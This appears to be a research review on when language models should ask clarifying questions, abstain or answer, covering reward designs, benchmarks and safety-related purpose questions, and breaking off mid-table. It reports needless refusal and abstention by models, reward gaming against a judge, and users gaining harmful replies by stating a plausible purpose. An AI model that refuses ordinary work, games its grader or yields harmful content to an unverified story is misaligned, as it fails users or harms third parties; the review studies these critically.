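These results are weaker than they first appear. The correlation concerns where the model asks, not how often. Clarifying questions appeared in 0.47% of messages before preference training and 0.93% after, but both figures are too small for the difference to mean much. The preference data were synthetic, and the count covers questions of every kind. Shaikh and colleagues found a similar decline in models trained on human feedback, whose agreement with people fell by about 40%. However, that figure averages clarifying questions with follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". None of these three studies had people rate the same replies with and without the next turn, which would test the explanation directly.

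Human ratings also can't be the only cause. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning versions were much worse at withholding an answer than at giving one, while the ordinary versions were slightly better at withholding. Training for reasoning typically rewards a correct final answer, so a clarifying question goes unrewarded even when no human rater is involved.

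### Judging a reply by the next turn

To keep models from answering too soon, Zhang, Knox and Choi score a first reply only after simulating the turns that follow it. The model writes six candidate questions and one direct answer. Simulated users, each with a particular meaning in mind, reply to each question, and the model then answers them. A candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the right answer. The direct answer ranks above any question with the same score.

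Suppose one user means the 1967 *Jungle Book* film and another means the 2016 film. The model can give the cast of either film but defaults to the 2016 one unless the user specifies otherwise.

| First reply | Answer for the 1967 user | Answer for the 2016 user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Scarlett Johansson" | Wrong | Right | 0.5 |
| "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 film?" | Right | Right | 1 |
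| "Do you mean a film or the book?" | Wrong | Right | 0.5 |

Both users reply "a film" to the question about the book, so the reply adds no useful information. Training therefore favours the question about the year, then the direct answer, then the question about the book. The tie rule also discourages questions when the model can answer correctly without asking. But when the model can't name either cast correctly, every candidate scores 0, and the rule favours a wrong answer over a question. The method doesn't let the model abstain.

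Zhang and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the answers match those the simulated users expected.

| Version of the model | How often it asks | Unambiguous questions | Ambiguous questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0% | 25.4 | 16.8 | 21.1 |
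| Always asks, trained on examples only | 100% | 31.0 | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| Always asks, then trained on single-turn ratings | 100% | 31.0 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Always asks, then trained on next-turn outcomes | 100% | 38.3 | 28.2 | 32.8 |
| Chooses, trained on examples only | 12% | 25.6 | 18.4 | 21.3 |
| Chooses, then trained on next-turn outcomes | 56% | 28.9 | 21.1 | 24.3 |

For the single-turn version, a program trained on 3.8 million ratings of individual replies ranked the same candidate questions. Ranking them by outcome instead improved results by 4.4 to 5.6 points for all three models. This suggests that single-turn ratings are a poor guide to which question is useful, which supports part of the reward explanation. It doesn't show that such ratings discourage asking, because every version in the comparison always asks.

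Asking also raised scores on unambiguous questions, even though there was nothing to clarify. Some of the gain may come from hints, because the simulated user had the expected answer when it wrote its reply. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow down the answer.

After training, the model that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question did so far more often, but it wasn't much better at recognising ambiguity. Its choices matched the annotators' labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. These figures imply that it asked for clarification on roughly 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the unambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that the labels are the wrong target, because asking helps only if the model can use the reply. A separate predictor of ambiguity matched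 the labels more often (59.0%) but led to a slightly lower score (23.9 against 24.3). The training and test questions both came from Google searches, so the experiment doesn't test whether the skill carries over to other requests.

### AskBench's reward for each question

A designer can also reward good questions directly. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a request, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. AskBench's developers used a method called GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for the same request:

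$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training encourages an attempt if A is positive and discourages it if A is negative. Small differences in the scoring rule can therefore determine what the model learns.

Zhao and colleagues removed details from questions about mathematics and medicine and listed those details as checkpoints. A judge model then scored each turn:

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
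|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the checkpoints | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | 1 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1 |
| Last | Asks another question | −2 |

AskBench's chest pain request lacks the patient's age and three other details. A model loses 0.8 points for asking "Can you tell me more?", earns 0.8 for "How old is the patient?", and earns 1 for a message that asks for all four details. The judge looks only at what the latest message asks, so repeating a question earns as much as asking it the first time.

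Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on AskBench's incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of conversations in which it resolved every checkpoint before answering rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. Training the same model to imitate example conversations raised accuracy only to 42.5% and halved its score on a separate set of health conversations.

The trained model also asked unnecessary questions more often. On the small IN3 test, the untrained model answered all the clear tasks directly, while the trained one did so for only 62.5% of them, probably five out of eight. The reinforcement learning used only requests with missing details, so it included none that the model should have answered at once. Zhao and colleagues regard the change as a cautious bias that developers can adjust, but they did not test an adjusted version.

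The skill carried over to new subjects. On incomplete graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 9.0% to 46.3%, and the share of questions with every checkpoint resolved rose from 15.0% to 83.6%. Some of the accuracy gain came from better answering, since accuracy on the complete science questions also rose, from 30.9% to 49.7%.

All these scores call for caution because the judge that gave the rewards also graded the tests, so the models may have learned to produce answers that it scores highly. A second version, trained to correct false claims, scored 99.2% on complete medical exam questions, up from 65.3% before training and above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Learning to correct users doesn't seem enough to explain that gain. The main trained model still beat the untrained one on incomplete questions when a different judge graded the answers.

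Other designs try to avoid rewarding useless questions. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) gives credit for questions only if the final answer is correct. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which concerns software tasks, first penalises questions whose answers are already in the request. Without that step, a model could score well for asking "answerable" questions by requesting information it already had.

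### Abstain-R1

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to abstain and say what is missing. One example gives an equation for x and asks for the value of x² + y, without defining y. The model earns 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explains that y is undefined. It earns nothing for giving a number. On an answerable problem, a correct solution earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1.

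This rule sets an implicit threshold. Suppose the model can solve 60% of answerable problems and can correctly name the gap in 80% of unanswerable ones. "I don't know" is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 on an unanswerable problem. If u is the probability that the problem is unanswerable, abstaining is better when

$$0.86u - (1-u) > 0.6(1-u)$$

which means that u must be above about 65%. Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable problems, the threshold would be about 41%, and the model would abstain much more readily. Their experiments show the same pattern:

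| Version | Abstained when unanswerable | Also named the gap correctly | "I don't know" when answerable | Correct when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Trained without the penalty | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable problems | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable problems, because it abstained needlessly only 1.6 points more often than the starting model. But the model in the last row, which had the same training without the unanswerable problems, almost never abstained needlessly, and its accuracy on answerable problems was ten points higher. Teaching the model to abstain therefore made it substantially worse on answerable problems than it would otherwise have been, though the general improvement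 from training partly hides this.

The reward also teaches the model to detect missing information but not to say when it can't solve a problem. If the model is confident that a problem has an answer but can't find it, a guess earns at least 0, while "I don't know" loses a point.

Some of the skill carried over to two question sets that Liang and colleagues had not used in training. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% in the first set and from 82.3% to 91.4% in the second. Needless abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first set, and Liang and colleagues did not report it for the second. Neither set tests whether the model correctly identifies what information is missing.

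Prompting achieved much of the same effect. With five worked examples in its prompt, the untrained model abstained on 59.2% of unanswerable problems and identified what was missing in 44.4%. Abstain-R1 also doesn't ask for the missing information, although a model that can say "y is undefined" has most of what it needs to ask for y. Its training excludes requests whose meaning is unclear and never includes a reply that supplies the missing fact.

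### PassiveQA

PassiveQA is the only method in this section that trains a model to choose explicitly among answering, asking and abstaining. Baidya fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples from four existing datasets. In one, about government rules, the model should ask when it needs another fact about the user. In another, about contracts, it should abstain when the contract doesn't mention the topic.

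The model must judge whether the user could supply the missing information, so PassiveQA builds a knowledge graph, a network of names and facts from the documents. If the model should ask for clarification on a training question that mentions something the graph lacks, PassiveQA adds a placeholder for it. A placeholder near the topic of a request is a signal to ask, while a topic missing from the graph is a signal to abstain.

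This works for "Am I eligible for the pension plan?", where the user can state their employment type and years of service. But a gap in the graph doesn't reliably show what the user knows. The program also adds a placeholder for "What do we know about Cove Reber?", where the user has already given the full name and wants the system to provide the facts.

The trained model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 55.6% across the three actions: 71.2% for answering, 63.4% for abstaining and only 32.6% for asking. The best system without this training averaged 35.3%, but on a different and smaller test. The trained model's score may also be too high, because its input partly reveals the right action. The input includes a list of missing facts, and for most of the data, GPT-4o-mini compiled that list and had to leave it empty whenever the right action was to answer.

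In conversations with several turns, the model chose correctly only 25.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% for single questions. Baidya blames a length limit that cut off earlier messages. For example, the model couldn't interpret "Did she win any awards for that performance?" because the messages that identified the person and the performance had been cut. The dataset labels this question "ask", although anyone who had read the whole conversation would know who "she" was. Some of the training data thus appears to teach the model to ask about things the user has already said.

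Baidya doesn't report how often the model asked about complete requests. In one published error, the model asked for clarification about whether a contract allowed sharing information with employees, although the answer was in the contract. The misleading placeholder came from a different question about the same contract. All the test questions come from the same four datasets as the training questions, so the results don't show whether the skill would carry over to new domains.

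Baidya argues that only training can make models ask for missing context. The paper's results don't fully support that, since a set of fixed rules, with no training, identified 40% of the cases that called for asking. Herlihy and colleagues found that a simple prompt made GPT-4 ask more often when a request lacked important details.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Gu and colleagues found that reasoning models often detect that a fact is missing but answer anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that, on questions that called for abstention, models first mentioned the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The models then kept reasoning, often trying repeatedly to solve the problem, and sometimes settled on a guess. In a small study, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones.

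The proposed remedy, a reward called SURE, penalises reasoning that continues after the model has noticed the gap. If the reasoning has n sentences and first mentions the gap in sentence k, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{correct} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n}$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 5. If it abstains after 20 sentences, it earns 0.625, and if it abstains after 8, it earns 0.8125. It could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the models shortened their reasoning instead.

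Training four small models with the SURE reward or either of two simpler rewards improved abstention. SURE improved it by about 15 percentage points on average.

| Reward | Reasoning length, unanswerable | Reasoning length, answerable | Change in accuracy when answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 tokens | 1,055 tokens | |
| Correctness only | 1,170 tokens | 1,068 tokens | −2 points |
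| Correctness, with a penalty for length | 243 tokens | 275 tokens | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 tokens | 689 tokens | −3 points |

The correctness-only reward improved abstention while barely shortening the reasoning, so long reasoning can't be the only reason models fail to abstain. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and practice on such questions may account for much of the improvement under every reward. SURE's clearest advantage is that it roughly halves the length of reasoning on unanswerable questions with little loss of accuracy on answerable ones.

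That small loss suggests that needless abstention didn't rise much, although accuracy alone can't distinguish needless abstentions from wrong answers. The study counts a clarifying question, a hedge and "I don't know" as the same thing, so it doesn't show whether the models asked more questions. The test questions were new but came from the same two collections as the training questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested the models on other reasoning tasks and found that they kept their abilities, but those tasks don't measure abstention.

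### Training that limits questions

Training need not make a model ask too many questions. Berant and colleagues penalized Gemma 2 9B for asking questions during training, varying the penalty from one conversation to the next. Before this training, the model tended to ask too many questions on AmbigQA. Afterwards it answered directly more often overall, but still asked more when a request was ambiguous.

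*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) bases the reward for a clarifying question on how much the user's reply helps. A separate model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the reply. The reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If the reply "the 2016 one" raises the probability of the answer "Scarlett Johansson" from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is about 0.59. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is zero. There is also a bonus for asking, but only when the request is ambiguous.

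Training can also teach a model to ask too few questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out what a user is referring to, which may take up to three questions. Before training, asking questions did not improve its accuracy, which was 78.2% when it asked and 79.2% when it never did. One trained version asked questions in all of the ambiguous cases and none of the unambiguous ones, and it stopped after the ideal number of questions 98% of the time. But in one run with GRPO, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end of the run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three.

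## Experiments on moral, safety and health requests

Lying to a friend is usually wrong, but it may be right if the lie protects the friend's life. A model asked to judge "lying to a friend" can't tell which case applies, and the reply to "Why did you lie?" could reverse its judgement. When a request could be harmful, the missing fact is often the user's purpose, and some users have a reason to lie about it.

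### ClarifyDelphi

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) used the lying example to introduce a model that asks questions about everyday moral situations. The model works with Delphi, an earlier model that reads a short description of an action and assigns probabilities to three judgements: bad, acceptable and good. Offering someone a cup of coffee is normally fine, but offering it to a toddler isn't, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?"

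The training method prefers questions whose possible answers lead to the most divergent judgements:

1. The model writes a question about a situation, having first learned from questions that crowd workers wrote.
2. A second model imagines two answers, one that supports the usual judgement and one that weakens it.
3. A third model adds each answer to the description of the situation, and Delphi judges both versions.
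4. The reward is the distance between Delphi's two sets of probabilities, P and Q.

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where H is entropy:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Suppose Delphi gives a lie told for money a 90% chance of being bad and a 10% chance of being acceptable, and reverses those figures for a lie that saves a life. The divergence between the two judgments is 0.53 bits. If the question were "What day was it?", neither answer would probably change the figures, so the divergence would be 0.

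As with the value of information, a question gets no reward if the reply can't change the judgement. But the reward doesn't depend on how likely each answer is. Almost any act becomes more acceptable if it saves a life, so a question can get a high reward because of an answer that hardly anyone would give. The reward also includes no penalty for asking, and ClarifyDelphi always asks a question, so the system chooses which question to ask without deciding whether one is needed.

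Pyatkin and colleagues tested the method on 500 situations. Human raters first judged each situation, then said whether they could think of one answer to the question that would support their judgement and another that would reverse it. The table compares the raters' verdicts with how often the imagined answers reversed Delphi's judgement.

| Method | Raters could think of both answers | Answers that reversed Delphi's judgement |
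|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 44% | 25% |
| Always ask a "why" question | 37% | 22% |
| Same model without the reward | 34% | 21% |
| Write up to 14 questions, pick the one with the highest divergence | 35% | 33% |

People rated ClarifyDelphi's questions the best, though for more than half of them the raters could not think of both answers. The method in the last row was much better than ClarifyDelphi at changing Delphi's judgements, but not at finding questions that people thought could change their own. Selecting strongly for divergence apparently favours questions that exploit Delphi's quirks as well as questions about morally relevant facts. The study did not test whether answering the questions led anyone to a better judgement, and most of the crowd workers lived in the United States.

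### Moral judgements without the option to ask

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026), Sauter and Schirmer measured how much such details affect language models. They took 302 dilemmas in which a person can either follow or break a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer then changed the descriptions in up to three ways: spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims close to the person deciding, for example by turning the hostages into "your family".

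Twenty-two models answered the dilemmas 60 times each, with varied wording and the two options in both orders. In the original versions, 19 models usually followed the rule. The added context made nearly all of them more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had strongly favoured the rule shifted about as much as the others.

A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of similar size. People responded most to a close relationship (12.2 points), then to vivid suffering (10.5) and least to the stated benefit (8.3), whereas the models, on average, responded most to the stated benefit. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to context as they did.

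Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that their two-option format leaves out "non-binary resolutions such as clarification requests or compromise". The results therefore can't show whether a model would have asked who the hostages were, but they do suggest which questions might be worth asking. A user can tell the model who the hostages are, whereas a description of their screams adds little that the reader couldn't have guessed. Even a relevant fact may not justify a question, because a model whose chance of breaking the rule rises from 20% to 30% will usually make the same choice.

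Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal assistant might need to apply a rule the same way whoever is affected, while a personal assistant might reasonably give weight to family ties. The legal assistant would then have no reason to ask about the relationship.

### Complying, refusing, helping partly or asking

Suppose a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media. The user might be a marketing student who wants to understand parody accounts, or someone planning a fraud. The model can comply, which helps both. It can refuse because of the possible harm. It can give limited help, such as explaining the platform's rules on parody accounts. Or it can ask what the information is for.

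*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the first three, but not asking about purpose, on 480 people who played users with either harmless or harmful motives. The participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was harmful, so their preferences don't show which responses are safe. Their second choice was a general answer without usable details, which produced less than half as many negative reactions as a flat refusal. It may have annoyed people less because it didn't mention that anything was missing. But a user who doesn't know that the model has withheld something can't explain why they need it.

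Limited help has become an explicit aim of training, notably in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), but it isn't reliably safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in three versions: one with a harmless purpose, one ambiguous and one malicious. The table shows how the models handled the ambiguous versions, which they almost never refused outright.

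| Response to the ambiguous version | Share of responses | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer to the original request | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without instructions can still reveal a weak point or a useful mechanism. But the models chose how to respond, so they may have given general answers to the riskiest requests. A language model graded the responses, and its harm ratings on ambiguous requests differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The gap between the first two rows is large enough that the main advice probably holds: if the model limits its help, it should answer a safer question properly instead of answering the risky one vaguely.

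*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the fourth option by measuring what happens when users state their purpose. It took 398 requests that looked harmful, gave each a harmless purpose, and had a simulated user talk to 14 models. The first replies supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information the user legitimately needed, depending on the model. This rose to between 37.0% and 75.2% by the end of conversations in which the user explained the purpose. When the user argued with a refusal without giving new information, the next reply was less useful than average.

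The explanations also made harmful replies more common for every model, though by very different amounts. The table shows the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply.

| Model | First reply | Whole conversation, with purpose explained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Some of the increase in harm scores comes from scoring each conversation by its worst reply, since a longer conversation has more chances to produce a harmful one. Harm scores also rose when the user explained nothing, but by less. When users stated their purpose without repeating the request, the next reply improved about as much as when they did both, but the harm score rose less than half as much.

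The models in this test didn't have to ask, because the simulated users volunteered their reasons. Some people would like to be asked. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with six people who use language models for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user had remarked to a model that alcohol affected him more as he aged, and it told him that it couldn't give medical advice. He would have preferred it to check what he meant. One professional, considering a request about where to buy methamphetamine, said she would first ask what the person was seeking, since it might be a way to avoid paying rent. The study has too few interviews to show how common these views are, but the professional's example shows how a user's answer could reveal a different problem that the model could help with.

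### System prompts that tell models to clarify

A developer can use the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, to tell the model to ask clarifying questions. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 72 system prompts on 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026). The prompts had eight priorities, including answering, refusing and clarifying, each in vague and more explicit versions.

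The vague clarify-first prompts contained advice such as "Check ambiguous intent before proceeding." The explicit ones told the model to ask when the ambiguity affected whether it should answer, refuse or redirect the user. The most detailed ones added that it should answer clearly safe requests and refuse clearly harmful ones without asking. This is close to a three-action policy for safety, with refusal in place of abstention.

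Gupta and Tanwisuth wanted to know whether prompts help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just make it refuse more. Either effect would make the model refuse more harmful requests, but the second would also make it refuse more harmless ones.

They measured the two effects separately. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless ones that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

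$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, its d′ is 2.12 and its c is 0.22. If a new prompt raises those rates to 90% and 20%, c falls to −0.22 but d′ stays at 2.12, so the model has only become more inclined to refuse. If the prompt instead raises refusals of harmful requests to 90% and leaves refusals of harmless ones at 10%, d′ rises to 2.56.

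The prompts mostly changed the inclination to refuse. The average c fell from 0.553 with answer-first prompts to 0.302 with refuse-first prompts, and more explicit wording lowered it further. The average d′ varied little across the eight priorities, from 2.25 to 2.46. It was 2.28 with clarify-first prompts and 2.46 with answer-first prompts.

The calculation counts every response other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, so a sensible question about a harmful request lowers d′. A lower d′ therefore doesn't show that asking makes a model worse at recognising harm. Nobody replied to the models' questions. A system prompt contains no information about the user, so it can't reveal a purpose that the request leaves out. A reply might, but the study doesn't measure that.

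Across all the requests, clarify-first prompts raised the share of responses asking for more information to 47.4%, from 32.3% under the other prompts. Both figures are surprisingly high compared with the rates in single-question tests, and neither measures how often the models asked about purpose. About three-quarters of the requests in the full set tested how models handle conflicting instructions, not whether they recognise harm. A small model labelled the responses without seeing the requests, and its final labels matched a human rater's on only 72 of 105 responses. The newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the results are weak evidence about them.

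### Asking before correcting health misinformation

In August 2026, Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, applied a cost for questions to conversations with people who have shared false health claims. A person who distrusts a vaccine because of a friend's illness may need a different reply from one who misread a statistic. At each turn, the model either asks another question or gives its final correction. It should ask when

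$$R_{\text{future}} - R_{\text{now}} > c \times n$$

where R is the quality of the correction, c the cost per question and n the number of questions. If n includes the new question and c is 0.01, a first question has to improve the expected quality by more than 0.01 and a fourth by more than 0.04. Quality, from 0 to 1, is the average of three ratings: how well the correction suits the user, how clearly it presents the evidence, and how useful its advice is.

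Song and colleagues trained three small models with this rule. GPT-4o-mini simulated users with three levels of health literacy and three levels of attachment to the false belief. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on one of the three sets of health claims.

| Method | Turns | Quality | Quality minus cost | Responses with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without asking | 5.00 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 18% |
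| Ask a fixed number of questions | 5.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 11% |
| Ask when unsure about the user | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 13% |
| Trained to weigh quality against cost | 3.56 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 6% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from asking questions, since the trained model scores only 0.01 above one that asks a fixed number. It needs about 30% fewer turns, but this hardly affects the final score because the penalty for asking is so small. Asking helped users who strongly believed the false claim slightly more than it helped those open to correction.

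With Gemma 4 on the PUBHEALTH claims, asking only when unsure had an overall score of 0.74 with 2.03 turns, while Song and colleagues' trained model scored 0.73 with 3.57. This contradicts their conclusion that their method has the best overall score in every setting. The trained model also made factual errors in 14% of its responses in this setting, compared with 1% when the same base model asked a fixed number of questions. The quality score doesn't include accuracy, which is a serious omission when the purpose of the conversation is to correct a false claim.

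Setting the penalty to zero during training led to 5.83 turns per conversation and lowered quality to 0.51. The penalty wasn't subtracted from the quality score, so the extra questions must have accompanied worse corrections. Penalties of 0.03 and 0.05 both led to 3.00 turns and a quality of 0.71, which suggests that the method needs some penalty but not a precisely tuned one.

All these conversations used simulated users. In a small comparison, six people preferred the trained model's responses to those of the fixed-question method 79.7% of the time. The exception was a participant from one of the groups the trained model is meant to help most, people with limited health literacy and a strong belief in the false claim. This participant found the fixed-question responses easier to follow and less confrontational.

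### When the stated purpose may be false

People who share a false health claim have little to gain by lying about why they believe it, but someone who wants help with a crime has a reason to lie. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives the example of a user who wants code to recover their own account, though the same code could be used to break into someone else's. The model can ask whose account it is, but it can't check the reply, and a thief can work out from the question what to say.

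Zheng, Morgan and colleagues simulated only users with harmless purposes, so their test included no users who lied about their purpose. The models saw only what users typed, so a malicious user who gave the same explanations would have received the same replies, including the harmful ones. A plausible story would often have been enough to get a harmful reply from a model such as Qwen3-Next-80B.

The objection shows that a question can't identify every malicious user, but asking can still be useful if some of them answer honestly, give up or reveal their purpose by accident. Suppose 95% of the people who send a request have a legitimate purpose. A full answer is worth 1 to each of them, and limited help is worth 0.5. A full answer to any of the other 5% does either 10 or 100 in damage, and limited help does a fifth as much. After asking, the model refuses anyone who reveals a harmful purpose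 and answers everyone else in full. If c is the effort of replying to a question, the average values are as follows.

| Response | Damage of 10 | Damage of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.45 | −4.05 |
| Give limited help | 0.375 | −0.525 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, if no malicious user lies | 0.95 − c | 0.95 − c |
| Ask, if half of them lie | 0.70 − c | −1.55 − c |
| Ask, if all of them lie | 0.45 − c | −4.05 − c |

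When the damage is 10, asking is better than complying even if half the malicious users lie, as long as c is below 0.25. If they all lie, the question only adds effort. When the damage is 100, asking and then believing the reply is better than refusing only if fewer than 19% of malicious users lie. None of these studies measured how many do, so a model shouldn't assume the share is that low.

A user's reply can also help the model limit its answer to what the stated purpose requires, instead of granting the whole request. The marketing student needs to know how to label a parody account and what makes a celebrity's style recognisable, but not how to deceive the celebrity's followers. Someone who falsely claimed to be a student would then learn only about marketing. This protection fails when the legitimate and harmful purposes require the same information, as with the account recovery code.

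The wording of the question also matters. "Are you the owner of this account?" suggests the convenient reply, while "What happened when you tried to log in?" may reveal a problem that the normal recovery process can solve. Pyatkin and colleagues discouraged their crowd workers from writing yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you intend to give it to a kid?" about an offer of coffee, for a similar reason.

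In some cases, the purpose should not decide the outcome. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with a written specification, includes a rule that research value must not outweigh a real risk of helping to cause mass casualties, "whatever purpose is stated". Asking about purpose is pointless there because no reply would change the response. At the other extreme, under the specification, the model should not refuse or weaken its answer when a request has an obvious legitimate purpose and any misuse is unlikely and minor, so it should answer without asking.

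The specification also gives weight to a user's decision to accept a risk that falls only on them, though not enough to override its other rules. For example, a model can ask whether an adult understands the danger of a long fast. But a user can't accept a risk on someone else's behalf. Nor does the specification let a stated purpose justify defaming an identifiable person, since a false accusation damages that person's reputation whether the user wanted it for a novel or for revenge.

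## Observation of deployed assistants and their makers' rules

Most tests of clarification use requests that researchers wrote, edited or selected. Logs of deployed assistants record what people typed and how the model replied, so they show how often models ask clarifying questions in ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for their models, and both want a model to seek clarification when it is unsure what the user wants.

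### WildChat, Bing Chat and MultiWOZ

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares three collections of English conversations. The WildChat sample has one conversation from each of 55,344 users, who could use several OpenAI models for free if they agreed to share their logs. Another 13,100 conversations came from Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that also ran on OpenAI models. The other 490 came from MultiWOZ, in which crowd workers talked to a person playing the assistant, with no language model involved.

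GPT-4o-mini labelled each message by its role in the conversation. A clarification resolves an ambiguity in what the other party wrote or clears up a misunderstanding. A follow-up builds on the previous message, as in "Can you make it longer?" Other labels covered rewording a request, correcting the other party, and giving more than was asked for.

To check the labels, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages themselves. At first they often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. After they discussed their disagreements and relabelled the messages, their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score against their final labels averaged 0.75 over all the labels and was 0.67 for clarifications. The sample had only seven clarifications, so the second score is very uncertain.

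Shaikh and colleagues found that models clarified in 2% of their turns and users in 6%, which they present as a threefold gap between models and people. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, and their users in 3%. Much of the gap may therefore come from the difference in roles, since a user whose request has been misread has more to clarify.

Models and human assistants differ more clearly in their use of follow-ups. Users of the models sent 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models did, while users in MultiWOZ sent 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. Under these definitions, a question about a missing detail, such as "For how many people?", could count as a follow-up, so the 2% figure may miss some of the questions that models asked about underspecified requests.

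Models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. For example, a user who asked for a story might also get a plan for writing one. A long reply can replace a clarifying question if it covers several readings of the request. Even so, users reworded or corrected their requests in about 23% of their turns with models, compared with 7% with human assistants. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the collections contain different tasks, so direct comparisons are difficult.

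WildChat users with several sessions began 10.7% of those sessions by rewording or correcting a request from the previous 30 minutes.

In WildChat, 12% of first turns contained a sign of misunderstanding, compared with 30% of turns that followed a turn with such a sign. Shaikh and colleagues describe failures as compounding, which suggests that an early question could prevent several later problems. But the same pattern would appear if some requests were harder than others. If no failure caused another, but a fifth of conversations had a 40% chance of a sign of misunderstanding in every turn and the rest had a 5% chance, these signs would appear in 12% of first turns and 28% of turns that followed a turn with one.

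### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues used WildChat to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests. Since the logs don't record which requests needed a question, they estimated this from what users did next:

1. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to read a user's message and predict what kind of message the user would send next, without seeing the assistant's reply.
2. They kept the requests for which this prediction was correct.
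3. They divided these requests into four groups by the predicted message and selected those with the most confident predictions.

The table shows the average results of seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the test portion of RIFTS.

| Predicted next message from the user | Example of a request | Correct response | Models that responded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction or rewording | "I need to remove a heart" | Ask for clarification | 2.0% |
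| Clarification | "What causes tailbone pain?" | Ask for clarification | 3.1% |
| Follow-up | Write a heading for a digital marketing agency | Follow up | 1.6% |
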